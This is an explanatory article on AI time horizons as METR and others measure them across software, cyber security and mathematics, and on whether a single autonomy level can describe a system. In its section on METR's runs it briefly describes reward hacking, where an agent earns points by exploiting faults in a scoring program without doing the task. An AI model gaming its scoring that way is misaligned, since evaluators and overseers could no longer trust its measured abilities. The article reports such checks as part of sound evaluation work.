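# AI time horizons across domains, and whether one autonomy level can describe a system

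## What a time horizon measures and how it becomes an autonomy level

A time horizon measures what an AI system can do by how long tasks take skilled people. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The measure applies mostly to AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line to work through a task in many steps without human intervention. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since plotted the horizons of new systems against their release dates. The chart is known well beyond researchers, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with helping to set off calls for a slowdown in AI development.

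An autonomy level ranks a system by how much it can do alone. Time horizons convert easily into levels because hours, days and weeks are already ordered. Levels appeal to people who write rules because a rule needs a threshold, which is easiest to set on a single figure. But a system's horizon depends on the domain, meaning a family of tasks that share inputs, tools and ways of being judged. An agent that can handle hours of programming may fail at a few minutes of clicking through a website.

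### How METR measures a horizon

Researchers used to track AI progress mainly with benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks scored by the share a system gets right. Systems start near zero on a benchmark but soon solve nearly everything, at which point the test is saturated and no longer shows the upper limit of what they can do. Scores on one benchmark also cannot be converted into scores on another. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, wanted a single scale that could cover both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do little more than continue a text, and the agents of 2025.

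They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, one of the longest tasks, takes eight hours.

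Task lengths come mostly from timing people. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no timings and estimated the length themselves. Each AI system tried each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure. The 50% horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to those results gives a 50% chance of success.

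Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon precisely. Let *p*(*t*) be a system's average chance of success on tasks that take humans time *t*. The horizon at success rate *q* is the *t* at which *p*(*t*) equals *q*. The function *p* must fall steadily as *t* grows, or there may be no single such *t*. Because *p* is an average over a particular collection of tasks, a horizon always describes a system together with a task collection.

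### The logistic model

METR fits a logistic curve with two numbers for each system: the 50% horizon *h* and a slope β. With time on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so that one step is one doubling, the model is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

When a task is as long as the horizon, log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* is zero and the sigmoid σ gives a success probability of one half. For other lengths, it is easier to use the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal *e* raised to the power β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*), so each doubling of human time divides them by *e* to the power β.

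Take β = 0.6 as an illustration. Since *e* to the power 0.6 is about 1.8, each doubling of task length cuts the odds by a factor of 1.8. For a system with a two-hour horizon the model predicts:

| Human time of the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.0 | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 3.3 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 1.8 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 1.0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 0.55 | 35% |
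| 8 hours | 0.30 | 23% |

This system's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. It fails about one in seven tasks that take a person 15 minutes and still completes nearly a quarter of those that take eight hours.

The 80% horizon is the same measure at a higher success rate. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, whose natural logarithm is 1.386. Dividing by the slope β, 0.6, gives 2.31 doublings, and 2 to the power 2.31 is about 5. The 80% horizon is therefore about one-fifth of the 50% horizon, or 24 minutes for the system in the table. Kwa and colleagues reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69.

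The same arithmetic at 99% gives a horizon some 200 times shorter, or 36 seconds. That figure is unreliable. One of the paper's main authors later wrote in a METR note that a real 99% estimate would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, with almost no faulty tasks among them. Even the 80% horizon is not fully independent, because only two parameters describe the whole curve. A system that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a flatter slope and a lower 80% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version with one slope shared by all systems predicted held-out results better than METR's separate slopes on all but one of twelve measures. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon and adds no information about how systems differ.

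A slope near zero suggests that task length does not predict difficulty in that domain. At β = 0.1, the 80% horizon would be about 15,000 times shorter than the 50% one, so the formula still gives a number, but not a useful one. The METR note gives a possible example from software. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, OpenAI observed no correlation between a job's price, a plausible stand-in for the hours it takes, and whether a model succeeded.

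### Human time as a yardstick

Time is an odd measure of difficulty, since some quick problems are very hard. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, said the aim was to factor out expertise. AI systems can answer olympiad mathematics questions that very few people can, yet they often fail at errands a little harder than booking a flight. He said human time is closer to a measure of how many actions a task needs. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving an easy differential equation may take competent people about equally long, though the second seems harder. Rein replied that other benchmarks already measure that kind of difficulty, and that it misses much of what people can do and AI systems can't. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) supports his view, reporting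 that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

Human time predicts AI success well on METR's own tasks, where its logarithm accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in average success rates. But *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which describes human time as a useful "common currency" between unlike tasks, also points out exceptions. Some simple spatial puzzles defeat AI systems, while other jobs would take a person extremely long and an AI very little time. Nguyen and Fithian found that even within the software tasks, difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

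A time horizon also depends on whose completion times are used. Kwa and colleagues had both maintainers and outside contractors fix a handful of real issues from one of the researchers' own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One issue, which required adding simple comments to ten Python files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and the AI models failed it in about 30 runs. Model performance was consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The same systems would have much shorter horizons if measured against people who know the project.

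### Common misreadings

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and the most frequent mistake is to read it as how long an agent can run. METR explains in the FAQ to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore work for far less than two hours. Conversely, running all night does not show that an agent has a long horizon if a person could have done the job in twenty minutes.

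Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The contractor experiment shows that the human reference is someone with little prior context, such as a new hire or a freelancer, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a system can do an experienced employee's day of work. METR adds that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which rarely comes with a full specification and an automatic score.

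A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that a system always solves half of them, or that it has an even chance on each. METR's data for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, fall in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell these groups apart would find the system much more useful than the 50% suggests, but one who couldn't would have to check everything. This is one reason why a horizon of *X* hours doesn't mean that users can safely hand over every task shorter than *X*. Another is that some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more.

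### Doubling time

Horizons vary so widely that researchers describe progress by doubling time, the calendar time in which the best horizon in a domain doubles. They estimate it by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 166 to 240). Over that period the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, a little under twelve doublings. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and estimated 196 days for the full series.

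Errors in the human times affect doubling times much less than they affect horizons. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.

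### From a horizon to a level

Turning a horizon into a level only requires choosing a series of task lengths and a success rate, then assigning the system the longest length its horizon reaches. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, uses a suitable series to project dates: a workday of 8 hours, a workweek of 40, a workmonth of 167 and a workyear of 2,000. A system with a 50% horizon of 50 hours would be at the workweek level. If the scale required 80% success, the same system, with β = 0.6, would have a horizon of about 10 hours and be at the workday level. A level therefore means little unless the success rate is stated with it.

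An autonomy level also depends on the absolute time horizon, which is less certain than the trend. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the system could be above or below the workday level. An error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction covers a fivefold range, as wide as the gap between a workday and a workweek. That error shifts a date extrapolated from the trend by about eight months, but it can decide whether a rule that starts at the workweek level applies. Even a statistical correction can matter near a boundary. One that METR (2026) described in March lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. METR's suite has too few long tasks for the newest systems, so METR marks figures above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,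 2026) describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

More careful statistics could narrow these errors, but autonomy levels also rest on a deeper assumption, that one horizon stands for all domains. The assumption came with the idea of ranking general AI by time, which Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed in 2023. He defined a "1-month AGI" as one that would outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for the task, and he meant tasks in general. Kwa and colleagues borrowed the month as a milestone but measured only software and research tasks. They say in a footnote that their forecast concerns a one-month horizon on software tasks, not one-month AGI. They add that a system with such a horizon might be significantly capable in general, since abilities in different areas of AI have tended to rise together.

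METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) names the choice of domain as an important limitation of the original result. In its FAQ, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and its note on misreadings puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software. A system at the workweek level for software would have a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour for visual computer use, which is below the lowest autonomy level. There is dispute over how much of such a gap is real and how much comes from timing people differently in each domain.

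A single autonomy level can describe a system whose horizons differ across domains only if those horizons double at the same pace and task length predicts difficulty in every domain. For example, if a system's horizon in computer use were always one-fiftieth of its horizon in software, one level and a conversion table would describe it completely. The table goes out of date if the horizons double at different paces, and it has no entry for a domain where length doesn't predict difficulty. In either case, an accurate description needs a profile that lists a horizon or level for each domain. Software, mathematics, computer use, driving and video differ enough in both respects to test these conditions.

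## Software and cyber security tasks

Software is the best-measured domain, with the longest series of horizon estimates and the most data on how long tasks take humans. Any weakness in its measurements is therefore likely to be worse in other domains. METR's suite mixes software engineering, machine learning and cyber security tasks, so its "software" horizon is an average over three related fields.

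### The tasks and the runs

The 170 tasks in the 2025 suite came from three collections. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin counts 66 single-step tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, 97 software tasks from HCAST that take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven AI research problems from RE-Bench that take at least eight hours. Nearly every horizon between one minute and several hours therefore depends on HCAST, which covers most of the trend since GPT-4.

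Human testers generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. When METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed during quality checks.

To measure a new model, METR connects it to a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and manages the loop of actions and results. METR tries out scaffolds on a small development set, fixes spurious failures, and then runs the agent six times on each task in the main suite, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where an agent earns the points without doing the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

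METR doesn't have the capacity to do this for every model. After its May 2026 update, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no horizon. METR warns readers not to treat the series as a complete record of the most capable systems.

### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced the 2025 suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a scoring program had errors or agents could too easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

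METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Horizon, 2025 suite | Horizon, 1.1 suite | Confidence interval on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 1.6 to 7.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min | 58 min to 2 h 50 min |
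| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

These figures predate the statistical correction of March 2026, so those for the newest models are somewhat too high. The additional long tasks improved precision. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on the 2025 suite and is 2.3 times the estimate on the 1.1 suite.

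The new tasks also made the trend steeper, because estimated horizons fell for old models and rose for recent ones. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the 2025 suite and 6.5 times on the new one. METR's fitted doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it never set rigid criteria for choosing them.

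The choice between these doubling times matters a lot for autonomy levels. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes to a 40-hour workweek takes 2.9 doublings. That would take about 19 months at the 196-day doubling time METR estimates for the full series since 2019, a little over a year at 131 days, and eight and a half months at 89 days.

The fast recent growth might partly be an artefact of how horizons are measured. The GPT-4 models of 2023 sit at the bottom of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, so later models could have crossed it quickly with a modest gain in ability. But growth has stayed fast above that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and a year later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That is 3.6 doublings, or about one every 100 days. If the true figure for Opus 4.6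 were five hours, the bottom of its interval, each doubling would have taken about 150 days.

METR also switched its evaluation software from its own system to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute. On identical tasks from the 2025 suite, the switch lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. Most of these differences are within the noise of repeated runs, though GPT-4o and o3 did score significantly better on the old system. On the new tasks, the two systems gave almost the same horizons for the three models METR ran on both. METR concluded that the switch explains only a small share of the changes in the table. Still, a horizon describes a model together with its scaffold, so a model tested in an unsuitable scaffold will look weaker than it is.

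### Why horizons above 16 hours were unreliable

The 1.1 suite began to run out of hard tasks almost as soon as METR released it. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote of the result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, which he remembered as about 14 and a half hours, to eight or 20.

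Saturation affects time horizons differently from ordinary benchmark scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores cluster near 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, and differences between models become too small to mean anything. A time horizon has no maximum. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to find the task length at which successes give way to failures. When a system solves many of the hardest tasks, there are too few failures to locate that length, so the estimate can be almost any large number.

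A rough calculation shows how little the 31 long tasks can settle. Suppose that all of them took people 16 hours, that the slope β was 0.6, and that an agent either always solved a given task or always failed it. The number of tasks it should solve depends on its horizon as follows:

| True 50% horizon | Expected number solved, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 11 |
| 16 hours | 15 or 16 |
| 32 hours | 20 |
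| 64 hours | 24 |

Each doubling of the horizon adds only four or five solved tasks. Luck in which tasks are in the suite can shift the count by five or six in either direction. An agent with a 16-hour horizon could therefore easily get the score expected of one with a 7-hour or 38-hour horizon. METR's actual intervals are even wider, probably because it also has to estimate the slope and gives tasks unequal weights.

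In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about figures above 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, repeated METR's warning about noise but said the model completed "some tasks" that take people roughly 16 hours. That would be a much weaker achievement than a 16-hour horizon, because by the logistic model, with β at 0.6, Claude Opus 4.5 should already complete more than a quarter of 16-hour tasks.

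### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already noted that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with a new set of tasks. METR estimates that the added tasks take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a report in MIT Technology Review. Some of the added tasks are also more open-ended. Kinniment and colleagues found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

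Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months on the original chart, which is much shorter than the 2025 paper's 207 days but close to METR's 131 days for models since 2023.

Longer tasks help with the saturation problem because systems fail some of them, and those failures put an upper bound on a system's horizon. But human times get harder to measure as tasks get longer. Lee puts the minimum pay for METR's testers at $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Three successful attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost at least $720,000, even if nobody failed. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for weeks. The alternative is to estimate the times, as METR did for 26 of the 31 long tasks in the 1.1 suite.

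Whether estimated times distort the trend depends on how the errors vary with task length. Suppose that an expert really needs time *t* for a task, but that the time on record is

$$t_{\text{recorded}} = c\,t^{a}$$

The constant *c* multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. The exponent *a* does, because the logarithm of the recorded horizon grows *a* times as fast as that of the true horizon. The true doubling time is therefore *a* times the measured one. If *a* were 0.9, a 100-hour task would look only 63 times as long as a one-hour task, and a measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true one of 118 days. If *a* were 1.1, the true doubling time would be 144 days.

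This kind of error is the main gap in the evidence that the trend is robust, because ErnestScribbler's reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, which corresponds to an *a* below 1, and AI progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

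Estimating horizons from longer tasks also relies on the assumption that human time still predicts difficulty at those lengths. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, which show whether difficulty for AI systems rises with human time. They say this is especially important as suites grow to include longer tasks.

### Tasks of the same length

Even at lengths the suite covers well, tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI. For example, on tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 solved about a third in all six runs, a third in none and a third in only some. If it had had an even chance on every task, it would have solved only about one in 64 in all six runs, so the tasks must differ in difficulty.

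"Always" is a little too strong when an agent gets only six runs at each task. If it solves a task nine times out of ten, it will succeed in all six runs about half the time, and if it solves a task one time in ten, it will fail all six about as often. The results for some tasks in the "always" groups are therefore less certain than they look.

Some of the variation comes from what METR calls messiness. Kwa and colleagues scored every task that takes people a minute or longer on 16 factors that distinguish their tasks from difficult real work, and agents did worse on the messier ones. In later work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. For instance, code may pass a program's tests even though a maintainer would send it back.

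The scoring method also affects what we can infer from the trend about other work. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America explains. A program can score every task in METR's original suite, so the suite samples the kind of work where this training works best. Horizons could be shorter and grow more slowly for software work that is harder to check.

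### Witkin's critique and METR's answers

Witkin argues that the chart says almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. He takes most of the evidence from Kwa and colleagues' own paper, which lists five ways in which the tasks differ from real ones:

- A program scores them, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements.
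- They involve no other agents to work with or compete against.
- Few of them require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few of them punish a single mistake.
- The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

On the messiest half of the tasks, no model in that paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

METR largely agrees with Witkin about realism and makes the same point in its FAQ. They disagree about which figure to publish as the main one. Witkin's 30% is a success rate at one moment, for models released by early 2025, and does not measure how quickly performance on messy tasks is improving. A horizon fitted only to messy tasks would answer his objection better, although splitting the suite would leave even fewer long tasks for each estimate.

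Witkin also objects that models may have seen the answers. About 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families that METR used from HCAST. Eleven of those 35 have public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves are public. If models had memorised some of these answers, their success rates would be too high on those tasks, and nobody could tell how much of a horizon was real ability.

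METR partly guards against memorisation by keeping some tasks private and using only those providers of open models that promise not to retain its data, which should stop the private tasks from leaking. It also describes checking each run for reward hacking and for a sufficient text budget, but neither check is designed to catch memorised solutions. Memorisation would distort the trend most if newer models had learned more of the answers than older ones. Comparing the trends on public and private tasks would show whether that had happened.

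Witkin considers the human timings the worst problem, because they are the chart's vertical axis. The HCAST team recruited 140 testers, mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees. METR used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task. Witkin says no one can generalise from three people in one social network to all software engineers.

METR estimates the time a skilled person needs, not the time software engineers in general need, and says that most of its testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The small number of testers per task matters less than it seems, because random errors in their times mostly cancel out over a hundred tasks or more. With the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler's test used for the spread between people, the average of three people's times would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6 for any one task. Including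 the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%.

Recruiting testers from one network is a more serious problem because its effect doesn't cancel out. If the testers are unusually fast or slow, every horizon is off by the same factor. METR thinks its human completion times are probably too long, because its testers lack the context that professionals have in their own jobs.

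Witkin also objects that METR paid its testers by the hour, which rewarded them for working slowly, but METR also paid bonuses that encouraged them to finish quickly. A tester who completed a task earned a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average number of hours testers took, and the fastest tester earned a further bonus of the full hourly rate times that average. On a task that takes four hours on average, working an hour longer than necessary would earn one more hour's pay, while finishing first would earn four. With only a few testers on each task, most had a reasonable chance of being fastest. However, a tester who had fallen far behind had little reason to hurry, and it is easier to fall far behind on long tasks. If this slowed testers more on long tasks, it would inflate the recorded times for those tasks more, and the doubling time would look shorter than it is.

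Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reports that one of the chart's authors has responded to criticism of the method by explaining why he thinks the central findings survive it. The evidence supports him better on the trend than on the time horizons themselves.

### A separate horizon for cyber security

METR includes cyber security tasks in its suite but gives one figure for the whole suite. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a horizon for cyber security alone, at 80% reliability. It first put the doubling time at eight months, which would multiply the horizon by 8 over two years, and later shortened it to 4.7 months, which would multiply it by about 34. Models released in 2026 have exceeded both trends.

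An 80% horizon can't be compared directly with METR's 50% horizons. Doubling times are easier to compare, because METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. The institute's doubling time of 4.7 months, or about 143 days, is within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023, while the earlier estimate of eight months is well above it.

The software and cyber security time horizons appear to be growing at similar rates, which is one of the two conditions for describing a system with a single autonomy level. A fixed conversion between them might therefore work for now. It would stop working if the 2026 models turn out to mark a lasting acceleration in cyber security but not in software.

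## Mathematics and science questions

Mathematics has no counterpart to METR's software suite, where people and AI systems attempt the same tasks under similar conditions. Researchers have instead converted scores on existing benchmarks into horizons, using their own estimates of how long the tasks take people. METR did this for nine benchmarks in July 2025 to check whether its software trend was an outlier. It needed benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and for which it could estimate human times.

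### From a score to a horizon

METR started from the logistic model it uses for software and added a correction for guessing. If *c* is the chance of guessing the right answer, the standard form of such a correction is

$$p = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

The chance of guessing correctly, *c*, is 1/*n* for a question with *n* options and zero for free answers. With four options, a model at its 50% horizon gets 62.5% of answers right, because it solves half of the questions and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly.

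For benchmarks with results for each task or for bands of easy, medium and hard tasks, METR estimated *h* and β by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed results most probable. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models on it had a slope β below 0.25. With a slope that low, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28.

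For other benchmarks, only one overall score per model is published, which is not enough to determine both *h* and β. METR therefore assumed that β was 0.6, the average on the software suite, and searched for the horizon at which the model's predicted average score equals its actual one.

A hypothetical benchmark shows when this shortcut is safe. Suppose a third of its tasks take people 5 minutes, a third take 20 minutes and a third take 80 minutes.

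| Overall score | Horizon if β is 0.6 | Horizon if β is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 min | 32 min |
| 90% | 6.4 h | 2.8 h |
| 95% | 16 h | 5 h |

The assumed slope hardly affects the horizon at a score of 60%, but it changes the horizon threefold at 95%, where every figure in the row is far beyond the longest task. METR warns that the shortcut can produce large errors for horizons far from a benchmark's median task length. On METR's own software suite, the shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method and always within a factor of two. It did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a slope well above 0.6, where OpenAI's o4-mini scored high and the shortcut gave it a much longer horizon than the detailed results support.

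To draw the trend, METR kept only models whose horizon exceeded that of every earlier model. This favours models whose horizons were overestimated by chance. Gaps in public leaderboards also affect the trend. One set of scores for the AIME, a US school mathematics competition, gave a steeper trend than the scores METR used in its main analysis, probably because it lacked models from early 2024.

### Where the human times came from

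MATH is a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The human times for the whole benchmark come from one person, Thomas Kwa of METR, who timed himself without a calculator until he had four examples at each level. He got 24 of 28 questions right.

METR estimated how long each AIME question takes instead of timing people. Contestants have three hours for 15 questions. Kwa, who took the exam four times at school, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, with the others spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. This gives about 5 minutes for the first question and 24 for the last.

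METR then adjusted these times for failure by defining a task's length as the total time people would be expected to spend if they tried it one after another until somebody succeeded. Its reference was a contestant who gets about 10 of the 15 questions right, roughly one of the best 250 in the United States. METR estimated that this person solves the first question 98% of the time and the last 10% of the time. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the last question's length rises from 24 minutes to about four hours. With a stronger reference contestant who solved it half the time, its length would be 48 minutes.

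The adjustment also makes the measured trend faster. It widens the range of lengths from fivefold to nearly fiftyfold, or from 2.3 doublings to 5.6, so the same improvement in a model's score counts as more than twice as many doublings. By this rough arithmetic, a doubling time of three months on the adjusted scale would be about seven months on the unadjusted one. One argument for the adjustment is that a question most people fail is harder than its working time suggests. But METR did not apply it to its software suite, where many human failures had causes that don't apply to AI models, and it notes that this may make software horizons look short by comparison.

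GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by specialists. Each question comes with time estimates from two experts, which METR averaged. These estimates are better evidence than METR had for the other two benchmarks, though they are not measured times.

### The results of 2025

The leading models of 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on mathematics, science questions and programming, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. On Mock AIME, a set of practice exams, the doubling time was about three months. METR's software suite was in the middle of this group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months. Horizons for computer use were far shorter, driving horizons grew much more slowly, and video length barely predicted difficulty.

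METR described each result as fairly noisy and relied on the overall pattern. That pattern is good evidence that time horizons also grew quickly outside software. It is weaker evidence that they grew at the same rate in mathematics and software, because the human times for the AIME include an adjustment that the software times lack.

### Why length stopped predicting difficulty on GPQA

On GPQA, GPT-4 Turbo did clearly worse on questions that take people longer, but the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did hardly any worse. METR found that the relationship between human time and success disappeared as the benchmark saturated, and it omitted models for which the slope of this relationship was below 0.25. On Mock AIME, however, the slope was about the same for weak and strong models.

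METR did not establish why o3-mini had both a long horizon and a low slope, but it proposed further analysis to see whether errors in the answer key were the cause. That explanation is plausible because a model that knows nearly all the material fails mainly on faulty questions and on gaps in its knowledge that have little to do with how long a question takes humans.

Suppose a model solves 88% of 15-minute questions and 86% of one-hour questions, after the correction for guessing. The slope between those points is 0.09, which puts the fitted 50% horizon at about 170 years. With METR's assumed slope of 0.6, the 86% score alone would give a horizon of eight hours. Neither horizon describes what the model can do, because the questions are too easy to show where it starts to fail.

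### A 2026 horizon for mathematics

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, estimated time horizons from problems with recorded human solve times. Project Euler is a website of problems that require both mathematics and programming, and each answer is a single number. The site records how long after publication each user first answered correctly. Holmes and Schmitt used 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026, with 3,840 attempts by 26 AI configurations. They took the human time for each problem to be the geometric mean of the five fastest solvers' times.

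GPT-5.4 had the longest 50% horizon, 4.3 hours, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 10.1 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed at 3.4 hours and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2.6 hours. A year earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a horizon of between five and six minutes. Holmes and Schmitt fitted a doubling time of about 75 days to the seven record-setting models, but call it a descriptive statistic, not a stable law. Only three or four of the 50 problems were longer than the top horizons.

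Human time predicts difficulty well on these problems, which is one condition for describing a system with a single autonomy level. For the three leading models, the 50% horizon is only two to three times the 80% horizon. This corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.4, steeper than on METR's software tasks.

The absolute horizons are much less certain, because they depend on how many of the fastest solvers define the human time:

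| Fastest solvers included | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 h | 2.7 h | 1.7 h |
| 5 | 4.3 h | 3.4 h | 2.6 h |
| 10 | 7.2 h | 4.3 h | 4.0 h |
| 20 | 17.9 h | 8.4 h | 9.2 h |
| 50 | 107 h | 37.5 h | 44.9 h |

GPT-5.4's time horizon is below the workday level when the human baseline uses the five fastest solvers, but well past a workweek when it uses 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro overtakes Claude Opus 4.6 once the baseline includes 20 people. Holmes and Schmitt prefer five because Project Euler times solvers from when a problem appears, so later solvers may have started hours or days late. But the five fastest are outliers in a large, skilled community. Holmes and Schmitt think a fixed panel of strong solvers would probably need longer, which would lengthen the horizons. Some of the fastest solvers may also have used AI.

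Changing the baseline from one solver to 50 makes the average problem about 12 times longer and GPT-5.4's horizon 40 times longer. The baseline therefore doesn't change every horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time may also depend on it.

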